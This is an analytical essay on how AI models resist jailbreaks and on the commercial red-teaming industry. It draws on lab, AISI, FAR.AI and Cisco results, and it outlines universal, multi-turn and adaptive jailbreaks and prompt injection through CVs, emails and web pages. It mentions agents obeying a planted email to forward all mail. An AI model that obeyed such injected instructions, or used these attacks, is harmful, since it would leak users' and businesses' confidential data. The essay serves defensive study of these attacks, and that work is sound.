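Testers will have fewer jailbreaks to find if models learn to resist them. The forecast that their work will disappear is easiest to defend if resistance is a by-product of intelligence, because labs will make their models smarter anyway. If resistance instead comes from attacking each system and repairing it, somebody has to keep doing that work. The evidence since 2025 mostly suggests that resistance comes from this targeted effort, although models that reason before they answer seem harder to break.

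### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute has probably attacked a larger number of well-defended models than anyone else outside the labs. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that FAR.AI published in December 2025, the Institute's Xander Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer one, though it had still broken every model it had tried.

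Davies credits the improvement to labs' investment in classifiers and extra training. His best evidence is that the team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological requests, but only about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model on other kinds of harm. The model was equally intelligent in both cases. Biological requests may be easier to recognize as harmful, but that seems unlikely to account for a thirtyfold difference. The simpler explanation is that the lab had worked hardest on blocking biological requests.

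Time to break is a crude measure, as Davies acknowledges. The ten-minute result came from a public attack that the team already knew, so it mostly reflects how long it takes to try an existing attack. A lab could turn ten minutes into several hours by blocking well-known attacks, which would be progress, but less than a factor of 40 suggests. But the attackers also had six more months to improve before the newer model came out, which makes the increase more impressive.

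Luck also affects how long a search takes. If a team has the same chance of success in every hour of searching and needs seven hours on average, it will still succeed within the first hour about 13% of the time. Comparisons based on one search per model therefore can't be precise. The number of hours also doesn't account for how many people were working or how skilled they were.

### How well capability predicts resistance

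Davies also showed results from a contest the Institute ran with Gray Swan. He plotted each model's resistance against its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions that he calls a flawed measure of capability. Models with higher scores were slightly more resistant (*R*² = 0.097, according to the published summary of the talk).

*R*² measures how much a straight line through the points improves on guessing the average every time:

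*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors using the line) / (sum of squared errors using the average)

A value of 1 means the line predicts every model's resistance exactly, and 0 means it doesn't help predict resistance at all. At 0.097, knowing the models' GPQA scores removes 9.7% of the squared error. The typical error shrinks by only about 5%, because the square root of 0.903 is 0.95. If guesses about a model's attack success rate were typically off by 10 percentage points without the GPQA scores, they would be off by about 9.5 with them.

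This doesn't show that capability makes no difference. *R*² measures how closely the points follow the line, not how steep the line is. It would be low if capability helped a little while differences in effort mattered a lot, or if the contest included only models of similar ability. But even the slight upward trend may overstate the effect of capability, since labs that can afford the best models can also afford the best safeguards.

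### FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* compares labs under the same conditions. FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. Some contain the harmful request, while others change its form, add context or follow up on the model's first answer. They can be combined in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI generated 1,000 combinations at random and had an experienced red teamer assemble another 500.

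The researchers used language models to draft 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they tested in three stages. An attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least 12 of another 24. Attacks that passed both stages were tested on all 72 requests and had to succeed on at least 75% to count as universal in that domain.

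| Model | Random attacks that were universal | Expert attacks that were universal | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

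The expert's attacks succeeded about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. They mostly exploited the same weak points that random search had found, and the expert hadn't tailored them to any one model.

All four models were their developers' flagships at the time, so a lack of intelligence probably doesn't explain the 448 universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI found no universal biological jailbreak on Grok 4.5, even with the expert's help, whereas the expert had found ten on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so. Better general judgment should have helped in all five domains, so an improvement in biology alone looks like the result of targeted work.

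FAR.AI attributes the strength of the two best systems to more than a year of work on layered defenses. Its experiment can't prove this because it compared finished products without varying effort and capability separately. The best-defended model may also be the most capable. In August, the security company F5 (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first for both security and capability, and Grok 4.5 last for security.

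FAR.AI's dollar figures are much less solid than its ranking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24, which is FAR.AI's spending divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of those found were close variants of each other. When FAR.AI accounted for this and for the cost of checking that an attack works reliably, its estimate rose to $206, or $954 for an attacker who skips the cheap first screening. All these estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

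The announcement also claims that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok in every domain. The full report doesn't support this. It counts any attack that was universal in at least one domain, and no attack on Grok was universal in biology.

### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose a fraction *p* of FAR.AI's 100 million combinations would be universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5. The chance that 1,000 random attacks all miss them is (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than three in every 1,000 combinations work. (Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *n* failures and no successes, the upper limit is about 3/*n*.)

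That limit is useful, but 0.3% of the 100 million attacks in FAR.AI's collection is 300,000, so the collection could still contain that many working jailbreaks. The $14,200 figure converts the same limit into money, so it applies only to someone drawing attacks at random from that collection. An attacker could spend less by getting lucky or searching more cleverly.

The rule of three doesn't strictly apply to the expert's 500 attacks, because they weren't a random sample. But their failure is probably more impressive than the random attacks' failure, since the same person's attacks were universal 77% of the time on Grok.

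These totals also leave out near misses, such as an attack that works on 70% of weapons requests, even though a criminal might find it very useful. FAR.AI's automated judges missed 23.6% of the successes that human reviewers identified. If they missed the same share for every attack, an attack would have to succeed about 98% of the time to be scored at 75%. The judges probably miss fewer of the clearest successes, so the real effect should be smaller, but some universal jailbreaks may have gone uncounted.

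The biggest gap is that FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which use a model's replies to decide what to try next. These cost too much to run on this scale, and FAR.AI says they can be especially effective against the best-defended models. One of the excluded methods it lists is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against such models, which the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026.

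### Why GPT-5.6 Sol both held and broke

In mid-July 2026, all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol failed. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published a few days earlier, says that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some kept working through long tasks in which the model looked for software vulnerabilities and developed ways to exploit them.

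Both results can be true because the Institute had much more information than FAR.AI. It could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the written reasoning of the model that screens conversations. It could also see immediately how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. FAR.AI used the public interface and didn't adjust its attacks based on their results.

Feedback like this can greatly shorten a search. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 tries. Real safeguards give less clear signals, but the same principle applies. The few hours the Institute needed are therefore a poor estimate of how long an ordinary criminal would take.

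The two groups also tested different versions of the system. Before releasing the model, OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks the Institute had reported, and FAR.AI tested the model afterwards. The Institute still expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

Something similar happened with the previous model, GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking the final version. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 either. A clean leaderboard result therefore shows that a system resists common attacks, which is valuable, but a skilled team with inside information may still break it within a day.

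### When OpenAI's model got smarter

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its classifiers, using attackers that adapted over a conversation. Sol resisted about as well as GPT-5.5, although OpenAI describes Sol as a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability. OpenAI warns that the test is still changing and that the results are only a rough guide. Still, if smarter models naturally resisted jailbreaks better, Sol should have outperformed GPT-5.5 here.

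The improvement came from the safeguards around the model. OpenAI added classifiers that read GPT-5.6 Sol's internal activity and pause an answer while another model checks it. It also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that computing would cost about $1 million.

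With the best universal jailbreak from this search, the model solved 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark during OpenAI's first round of tests. After further repairs, it solved none. That second result covers only the attack OpenAI had repaired against, so it doesn't show how the system would handle a new one.

With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. Earlier research had found that jailbroken models often gave worse answers, which offered some accidental protection. According to FAR.AI, newer research suggests that this drop in quality disappears as models become more capable. If so, each successful jailbreak is more useful to the attacker when the model is smarter.

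Focused training can improve a model's resistance to prompt injection. On OpenAI's tests of attacks hidden in search results and software responses, GPT-5.1 scored 0.423 out of 1 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910. *OpenAI unveils GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6 against attacks* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 with an attacker model built to find such weaknesses. The cheaper and less capable Terra version scored higher than Sol, at 0.946, so the results don't suggest that the smarter model was safer. The tests use known kinds of attack, so the scores may overstate how well either model would resist new ones.

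### Bare models and persistent attackers

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for Cisco, a company that sells AI security products. They ran 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks that developed over several turns. They tested the models without product filters, so the results are better evidence of the models' own resistance than FAR.AI's leaderboard is.

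The ranking changed a great deal when attacks continued over multiple turns. Against GPT-5.4, 2.74% of single prompts succeeded, compared with 24.68% of multi-turn attacks. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rate rose from 18.10% to 73.35%. Multi-turn success rates ranged from 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off.

Larger models weren't reliably safer. Multi-turn attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano only 12.18% and 12.61% of the time, about half the rate for the larger flagship, GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, at 16.20% against 11.16%. The Opus difference could easily be noise, since Cisco averaged only about 97 conversations per model and attacks within a conversation aren't independent. The gap between GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions is less likely to be noise.

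Some of the results reflect the test more than the models. All three Amazon models did better against multi-turn attacks than against single prompts. An attacker with several turns could always open with a single prompt that works, so more turns can't make a model safer. The multi-turn attacks must have been a poorer choice for those models. Conley and Chang also included profanity and hate speech, which labs may have worked on less than weapons, so their percentages don't measure the chance of getting help with a serious attack.

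The Cisco study's best evidence that resistance comes from smarter models is its test of Grok 4.1 Fast, where turning on reasoning cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.30% to 43.47%. FAR.AI likewise says that higher reasoning settings generally make models harder to jailbreak. Garriga-Alonso's confusion theory predicts this, because a model with time to think is more likely to notice that a strange request is a forbidden one.

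Reasoning made much less difference in the open-weight models that Ri and colleagues tested. The benefit may depend on how the developer trained the model to use its reasoning. Although reasoning helps, it doesn't make up for differences between developers. Even with reasoning, Grok failed more than three times as often as Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that failed against 13.53% of the attacks.

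Conley and Chang cite a meta-analysis by Ren and colleagues that may explain why researchers disagree about whether more capable models resist jailbreaks better. Scores on tests with fixed attacks rose closely with models' general ability, but scores on tests with adaptive attackers were relatively weakly related to it. A smarter model may recognize more of the tricks in a fixed collection and still struggle against someone who learns from each refusal. A lab that relied on fixed tests could therefore mistake an increase in general ability for better security.

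### Attackers get more computing power too

Even if effort explains most of the progress, attackers can also increase their effort. In their study of scaling, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues found that attackers who used more computing power succeeded more often, including against models trained on earlier attacks. When defenders doubled the computing power used for this adversarial training, attackers could restore their old success rate by using less than twice as much as before.

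Small differences in these rates compound. Suppose that every time the defender doubles its spending, the attacker has to spend 1.5 times as much. After ten doublings, the defender is spending 1,024 times its original amount and the attacker only about 58 times. The defender may still win if it started with far more money, or if a jailbreak isn't worth 58 times its original cost.

Because adversarial training works better on larger models, defenders might eventually gain the advantage. This is a smaller role for capability than Garriga-Alonso gives it, since defenders still have to do the training. The study used models far smaller than today's and didn't include the classifiers and account bans that protect commercial systems.

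Go programs are the classic example of great ability without much resistance to attack. KataGo plays the board game far better than any human. In 2022 and 2023, a team that included FAR.AI's Adam Gleave and Kellin Pelrine trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. Amateurs could beat this opponent, but it won by steering KataGo into positions that KataGo badly misjudged. Human experts could learn the trick and use it without computer help.

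In 2024 members of the same team tested three defenses. They trained the program on hand-made examples of the weakness, put it through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and tried a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three. Go should have been an easy case, since the rules are fixed and nobody disputes who won.

The Go programs are good evidence that skill doesn't automatically bring robustness. Like the image-classifier studies, they are weaker evidence about what labs can achieve, because the attackers could play as many games as they liked against a program that didn't change and had no monitor for suspicious moves.

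### The price of classifiers

Targeted effort would be a poor answer if it made models slow, expensive or annoying. Early classifiers had some of these drawbacks. Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that its 2025 system cut the success rate of a large set of artificial jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The system also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38 percentage points of ordinary traffic, or 3,800 more requests per million.

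In the newer system described by Cunningham and colleagues, a light check reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computation. The system used a fortieth of the computation of a simpler version of their design and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The expense of running classifiers is therefore becoming a weaker excuse for leaving a model poorly defended.

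Most of those 500 refusals probably still affect innocent people. Suppose ten requests in every million come from someone trying to build a weapon. If the classifier catches all ten, the other 490 refusals are mistakes. Lowering the error rate further helps, but dangerous users are so rare that false alarms will outnumber them for a long time. A researcher who works on viruses every day will see far more of these mistakes than the average user.

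OpenAI accepted more inconvenience with GPT-5.6. Its safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those for earlier models, though users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. In biology, by contrast, the model itself became less cautious. It answered 98.9% of harmless requests, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, while its rate of safe responses to the most severe requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. Good classifiers may allow a lab to relax the model's own refusals, but safety then depends more on the classifiers.

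On deliberately difficult test cases, OpenAI's monitoring caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology conversations and 80.6% of the cyber ones. Suppose a cyberattack needs five answers that the monitor should block, and each has a 19.4% chance of getting through. If the five outcomes were independent, only about one attempt in 3,600 would get all five answers. But a jailbreak that gets past the monitor once will often do so again. That is why labs worry so much about universal jailbreaks, and why an average catch rate is a poor guide to how often a determined attacker who has found one will succeed.

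### Models that anyone can download

None of these classifiers come with an open-weight model. Davies said defenders had made much less progress against attackers who can change the weights directly and remove any guardrails. According to the summary of his talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The difference may be even larger for someone who can retrain a model, because they don't need a jailbreak.

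In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI reports jailbreaking the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro with success rates of 98% to 100% in every domain it tested. The researchers used DeepSeek's official service and needed neither their own copy of the model nor advanced expertise. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. FAR.AI then used a jailbroken copy to draft many of the harmful requests for testing the closed models on the leaderboard.

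Other companies have found similar weaknesses. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* mentions an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, in which multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts. Against Mistral Large-2, they succeeded more than 90% of the time. F5 reported in August 2026 that open models were catching up with closed ones in capability but not in security. Both companies sell protection for AI systems, so they benefit from alarming results, but FAR.AI, a non-profit, had similar findings.

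Open-weight models limit how much a lab can achieve by securing its own products. Suppose that in January a closed model becomes able to help with a dangerous virus, and its safeguards stop every attacker. If an open model reaches the same level in July, those safeguards have delayed attackers by six months. Governments and hospitals could use that time to prepare, which may be very valuable. But jailbreak testing can't extend the delay, because anyone who downloads the open model can remove the protections that testers helped to build.

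## What work is left for outside companies as labs improve

Customers and investors kept spending on testing companies between 2024 and 2026, even as labs made their best models much harder to break, so better defenses don't seem to be putting these companies out of business. But the companies now attack agents more than chatbots and automate much of the attacking. Some have sold themselves to larger firms.

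### From chatbots to agents

In 2023 Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, later co-founders of Gray Swan, found that a string of random-looking characters could get a request past the safeguards of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The attack no longer works, but according to *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a Forbes profile of Gray Swan, discovering it gave them the idea for the business. OpenAI became the first client and used Gray Swan's technology to test whether its o1 models would produce violent content or malicious code.

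Gray Swan opened its public Arena in September 2024, when most AI applications were chatbots. Fredrikson told Kahn that contestants could jailbreak every vendor's models fairly easily. Open models from Chinese labs often took only minutes to jailbreak. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took many hours, but a clever contestant could usually jailbreak them within about a day. The most successful attacker was a lawyer from Melbourne.

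Gray Swan's announcements from 2025 show that the contests expanded that year to attacks hidden in images, attacks on agents and attacks on a model's internal reasoning. In October 2026 the company launched its largest contest, on indirect prompt injection. Contestants now had to make an agent misuse its tools, whereas in 2024 they only had to get a chatbot to write something forbidden.

Fredrikson says these attacks take much more technical expertise to set up, so fewer people are both able and willing to attempt them. Membership of the Arena's chat channel hasn't fallen, but he says it would have without a lot of work by the company.

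Low pay may be part of the problem. Forbes describes a security engineer who earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges over almost a year, or less than $10 each. He started because he enjoyed watching models fail. People like him may happily spend an evening on wordplay, but fewer will first learn how an agent's software works. Gray Swan now offers beginner challenges, training certificates and a route from the contests to private testing work. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could still become competent without years of practice.

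The move to agents helps explain why stronger models haven't ended the demand for testing. Labs fixed many of the weaknesses that the 2024 contestants exploited, but developers then gave models browsers, email accounts and control of whole computers. Each of these gave attackers a new way in. In *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a Latent Space podcast interview with Fredrikson and Kolter, Fredrikson says that Gray Swan's work for labs has shifted from mostly chat and content rules to mostly agents. This demand will last only while developers keep adding abilities faster than they secure them.

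### Automated attackers

Gray Swan is also replacing some of its own human red teamers with automation. Kolter says in the same interview that Shade, the company's automated attacker, did better than human red teamers in a recent competition. Fredrikson adds that Shade finds more vulnerabilities than humans when the tasks are specific and time is limited, but he doesn't think it has reached superhuman red teaming yet. His qualification is more informative than Kolter's claim because both men sell Shade.

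The time limit favors software. Suppose a person tries 20 attacks in a day, each with a 5% chance of working, while a program tries 2,000, each with a 0.5% chance. The person can expect one success and the program ten. But the program won't find a flaw that only the person would think of, however long it runs.

Some results for Shade are consistent with this. VentureBeat reports that its attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, succeeded in coding tasks 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% of the time with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. So some scenarios must have been much harder than others, and 100 attempts weren't enough to succeed in all of them.

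Shade failed even after 200 attempts when the same model was operating a computer with extra time to reason. A lab learns little from repeating a test that its model always passes, so the testing company has to build a harder one or lose the sale.

Labs can build automated attackers too. Kolter says frontier models are bad at red teaming because their safety training makes them refuse, so a good attacker has to be a specialized model trained on data from skilled people. But labs can remove the refusals from their own models, and OpenAI has already used its own attacker on GPT-5.6.

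Labs would find it harder to reproduce Gray Swan's record of the attacks thousands of people have tried. That record is probably the company's main advantage, though labs that sponsor contests also receive data from them.

Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* claims that no internal team can match the variety of the company's crowd. If that is right, people can find new kinds of attack and software can produce thousands of variations on each. Novee, another security company, already works this way. Its researchers found a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that let attackers run their own programs on a developer's computer, according to Help Net Security's *Novee introduces autonomous AI red teaming to hunt LLM vulnerabilities* (2026). Novee says it uses such findings to train its attacking agent. A company organized like this needs fewer human attackers, but they have to be better than the average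 contestant.

Automated attacks also need information about what to look for. DeepKeep (2026) says that fully automated testing is often less comprehensive because it ignores the customer's knowledge of its own business. The company sells a tool that lets a customer's security staff steer an automated attack, so it has an interest in saying this, but the point is reasonable. Without the customer's knowledge, a program can't recognize that a dull-looking spreadsheet contains next year's prices.

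### Five companies in 2026

Gray Swan raised $40 million in May 2026, at a valuation Forbes puts at $200 million. In its press release, Gray Swan claims more than 20 customers and citations in 11 recent system cards, including cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The citations show that labs used its tests before releasing models, but not that a test result delayed a release or changed a model. Labs still supply most of Gray Swan's revenue, so selling to other businesses is mostly a plan for growth.

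Alice, an Israeli company formerly called ActiveFence, spent eight years cataloguing the worst material on the internet and now uses that archive to attack AI models. It tests models for labs before release, then sells simulated attacks to businesses that use AI. Dina (2026) reports in *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* that the August round brought the company's total funding to $280 million. Press estimates of its valuation range from $700 million to nearly $1 billion.

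HiddenLayer, which focuses on protecting AI systems while they are in use, raised $100 million in September. Arghire (2026), in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, says the company will invest in securing coding agents. HiddenLayer (2026) had already announced in March that customers could use its product to reconstruct everything an agent did in a session and block harmful actions as they happened.

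These three companies all raised large sums, but Gray Swan, which depends most on labs, raised the least. Investors may see more money in protecting ordinary businesses than in testing models for a handful of labs. This is weak evidence, though, because Gray Swan is also younger than the other two.

Promptfoo makes software that developers use to test their own AI applications, and it offers a free, open-source version. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it had agreed to buy the company and would build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its platform for business agents, once the deal closed. OpenAI promised to keep developing the open-source version. It also said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools, though this could include companies where only a few programmers use the free version.

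Haize Labs no longer operates as an independent company. Leonard Tang started it in 2024, and it worked on red teaming and safeguards for frontier labs. On 17 September 2026, Beacon Software, a Toronto company that buys small software firms and adds AI to their products, announced that it had acquired Haize for an undisclosed price. The Next Web's *Beacon buys Haize Labs to stop its AI agents going wrong* (2026) reports that the team will become Beacon's applied research group and that Tang will be in charge of the AI system Beacon uses across its 45 companies.

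*Beacon buys New York's Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* (Scott, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Air Canada and Deloitte among Haize's past clients. Haize's staff will now help make AI reliable for businesses that Beacon says range "from campgrounds to construction companies". This work may well be useful, but it is very different from testing the most capable models before release.

Promptfoo and Haize show two ways an outside tester can disappear even if demand for its skills doesn't fall. A lab can buy the tools and offer them to its own customers, or a software company can hire the whole team to make its products work.

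### Buyers, exits and missing failures

Established security vendors have bought testing companies too. Cisco, whose study of 15 closed models was described earlier, acquired Robust Intelligence, a maker of AI filters and testing tools. *Realm Labs*, a profile of another startup, cites that purchase as a sign of buyers' interest in the field. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, and Check Point bought Lakera. Red Hat, which sells software to businesses, bought Chatterbox Labs, according to PrivSource's *AI & Machine Learning Acquisitions in 2025*.

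Such purchases make commercial sense because the acquiring company gets specialists and a product it can sell to thousands of existing customers. A bank that already buys its network security from Cisco, for example, may prefer to add AI protection to the same contract rather than deal with a startup. But the testing that was an acquired startup's whole business may become one of many features the new owner sells.

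Alspach (2026) reports in *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* that Presidio, which sells and installs other companies' technology, increasingly tries to distinguish startups with lasting value from those that offer only narrow features.

All these companies attracted a buyer, an investor or at least a journalist, so the sample favors successful companies. Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map* (2025), a directory kept by a vendor, listed 457 AI security vendors in October 2026 across 14 categories, including red teaming. The five companies compared above are about 1% of that total. Most of the others have no public record of revenue or customers, and a directory of current vendors can't show how many have given up.

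Failures are also harder to see than successes. A startup that raises $100 million announces it, while one that runs out of money may just stop updating its website. A sale can also hide a failure, because a buyer may pay very little for a struggling company just to hire its engineers. Beacon didn't disclose what it paid for Haize, so outsiders can't tell whether Haize's investors made a lot of money or only limited their losses.

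Mindgard, which Lancaster University researchers started to sell automated red teaming, is another unclear case. IQ Capital, an early investor, lists its holding as "exited" in *Mindgard* without explaining how. It could have sold its shares at a profit or a loss while the company kept operating. None of the companies named here is known to have closed, but this is weak evidence about the failure rate among hundreds of smaller ones.

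New companies are still joining the market, often to sell protection. Denis Shilov became well known in 2024 for a single prompt that could jailbreak most models. SiliconANGLE's *White Circle raises $11M* (2026) reports that he now runs a startup selling filters and monitoring, with backing from people at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What funding shows

Funding is decent evidence of demand, because investors back companies whose products they expect people to buy. CFi.CN's *AI安全市场爆发式增长 HiddenLayer获1亿美元融资* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that HiddenLayer raised $100 million, up from $50 million three years earlier, when the market still doubted that attacks on AI would become common. It also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that businesses will spend $2.83 billion on AI security tools in 2026, up 83% in a year, and close to $4.78 billion in 2027. Jailbreak testing accounts for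 only part of that spending.

HiddenLayer's annual recurring revenue reportedly grew more than tenfold in a year, to tens of millions of dollars. New customers accounted for more than 90% of the growth. If they signed annual contracts, most of them haven't yet had to decide whether to renew.

Even a high renewal rate wouldn't show that a product prevents harm. Suppose a bank installs a filter and has no serious incident for a year. The filter may have stopped attacks, or nobody may have attacked. The bank could also have switched to a better model. To measure the filter's effect, testers would have to attack the same system with and without it, adapting their attacks to the filter.

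Mindgard sells tests of other vendors' filters. Its representative told SecurityBrief US that buyers need evidence of which attacks a control stops and where it starts to fail, so that they can challenge their suppliers. Mindgard profits from this argument, but if many buyers lack such evidence, a poor filter with a good sales team could outsell a better one.

The companies plan to spend much of their new money on sales. Gray Swan lists go-to-market operations (sales and marketing) first among the uses of its $40 million, and CFi.CN reports that HiddenLayer will spend mainly on sales and distribution while continuing to fund engineering. This is normal for startups at their stage, but it means that a $100 million round does not provide $100 million for safety research.

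### How exposed each product is

The four products described at the start face different threats, so a testing company could lose almost all its work on one and still grow because of another.

| Product | What a better model removes | What a lab can absorb | What automation replaces | What stays because only the customer can define the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of unreleased models | Easy jailbreaks, so each finding takes longer | Most routine testing | Repeated attempts and variations on known attacks | Very little, because the customer is the lab and it writes the policy |
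| Tests of finished applications | Tricks that rely on a confused model | Standard tests that come with its agent platform | Rerunning a list of attacks after every update | Deciding which actions count as failures in this business |
| Runtime filters | Some of the mistakes a filter would have caught | General filters for weapons, hacking and known injections | Much of the human review of alerts | Policies on who may see, change or send what |
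| Attack data from contests | The value of old chatbot jailbreaks | Collecting attacks from its own traffic and attackers | Large numbers of ordinary attacks | Scenarios built around the customer's own tools |

Outside companies seem most likely to lose the work of testing unreleased models, because labs have both the means and the motive to do it in-house. Yet labs still pay outsiders for these tests. Holmes, in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind hired Irregular, a startup formerly called Pattern Labs, to investigate how people might misuse their models for cyberattacks or fraud. Outsiders bring new ideas and can give an outside opinion on a lab's work, which the lab can't do itself. These benefits justify hiring a few excellent specialists, but they aren't enough to support a large industry.

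Standard tests of applications are becoming cheap. ASAPP, whose AI agents deal with other companies' customers, built its testing program on Promptfoo. The program screens for more than 50 types of vulnerability and records the attack success rate for each model update, according to Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems* (2026). One test checks whether someone can pressure an agent into legal or business commitments that it has no authority to make. Consultants who offer only these tests have little left to sell once software can run them automatically.

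Filters are safer from competition by the labs for now, because each customer wants different rules. Kolter says that filters like Gray Swan's Cygnal add little cost because they are quite small compared with the models they protect. But their small size is also a technical weakness, because it leaves them open to the gaps that cryptographers found in filters weaker than the model they protect.

Attack data loses value fastest. Training a filter on role-play tricks from 2024 won't help it much in catching instructions hidden in a calendar invitation. A company therefore has to keep collecting new attacks, even as they get harder to carry out and capable contestants get scarcer.

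### Rules that a lab can't write in advance

Suppose two shops build assistants on the same model. The first lets its assistant refund up to $50 without approval, while the second requires a manager to approve every refund. Refunding a customer $40 without approval is then allowed in the first shop but a violation in the second. Because the rules conflict, a lab can only train the model to follow whatever rule a shop gives it.

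Better models will probably follow such rules more reliably, which will eliminate many failures. But a rule can be incomplete. Suppose the first shop allows refunds only for damaged goods, and a customer finds a photo of a broken mug online and sends it in. The assistant believes the photo and issues the refund. Whether this counts as a failure depends on how much fraud the shop will tolerate to keep honest customers happy. The lab doesn't know how much that is, and the shop may not have thought about it until a tester sends such a photo.

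Tools create a similar problem. Kolter uses Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", three conditions that together make prompt injection dangerous: the agent reads material from untrusted sources, has access to private information, and can send information out.

A company might use an AI assistant to read job applications, connect it to the salary database in March so that it can suggest offers, and let it email candidates in June. An applicant could then hide a line in a CV that tells the assistant to email back everybody's salary. None of the three decisions would look reckless, and the lab wouldn't be involved in any of them. A company with 20 tools has 1,140 possible combinations of three, so even its own staff may not notice which ones are dangerous.

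Snowflake, a data company that has invested in Gray Swan, looks for this kind of failure in its own agents. Forbes reports that it uses Gray Swan's software to search for instructions on outside websites or in outside tools that could make an agent send confidential earnings figures to an attacker.

The checks a company uses for its staff may not protect its AI agents. Latent Space describes a contest in which Gray Swan's red teamers could either trick people with fake messages or hijack AI agents doing the same browser tasks. Skilled attackers fooled the people 60% to 70% of the time, and three of the models did better than the people. But Fredrikson says some leading models will still obey an email claiming that everything is a simulation and asking them to forward all future mail. Hardly any employee would fall for that, so few companies have a procedure to prevent it.

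A filter configured with the company's rules, such as Cygnal, can catch some of these failures when the agent acts. Suppose an agent has spent three hours on a report when it reads a page with hidden instructions. Stopping it immediately would waste the work, and the agent might have ignored the instructions anyway. Cygnal can instead let the agent keep writing and block any attempt to send the sales figures to an unknown address. Its rules must specify which figures are confidential and which addresses are allowed.

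Fredrikson says customers often come after releasing a product, running into trouble and failing to fix it by rewriting the agent's instructions. The founders are explaining why people need what they sell, but the explanation is plausible. An agent in the middle of a long, difficult task also has to keep track of a list of rules, and attackers try to confuse it about which ones apply.

Some of these problems don't need an AI security company. If the recruitment assistant doesn't need individual salaries, the business using it can remove its access to them, and then no hidden instruction can make it reveal them. Kolter accepts that ordinary permissions can enforce rules like this. He thinks filters are needed for rules that are specific to one business but too vague to write as fixed permissions. For example, an agent might be allowed to discuss delivery dates with a supplier but not to reveal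 how desperate the business is for the parts.

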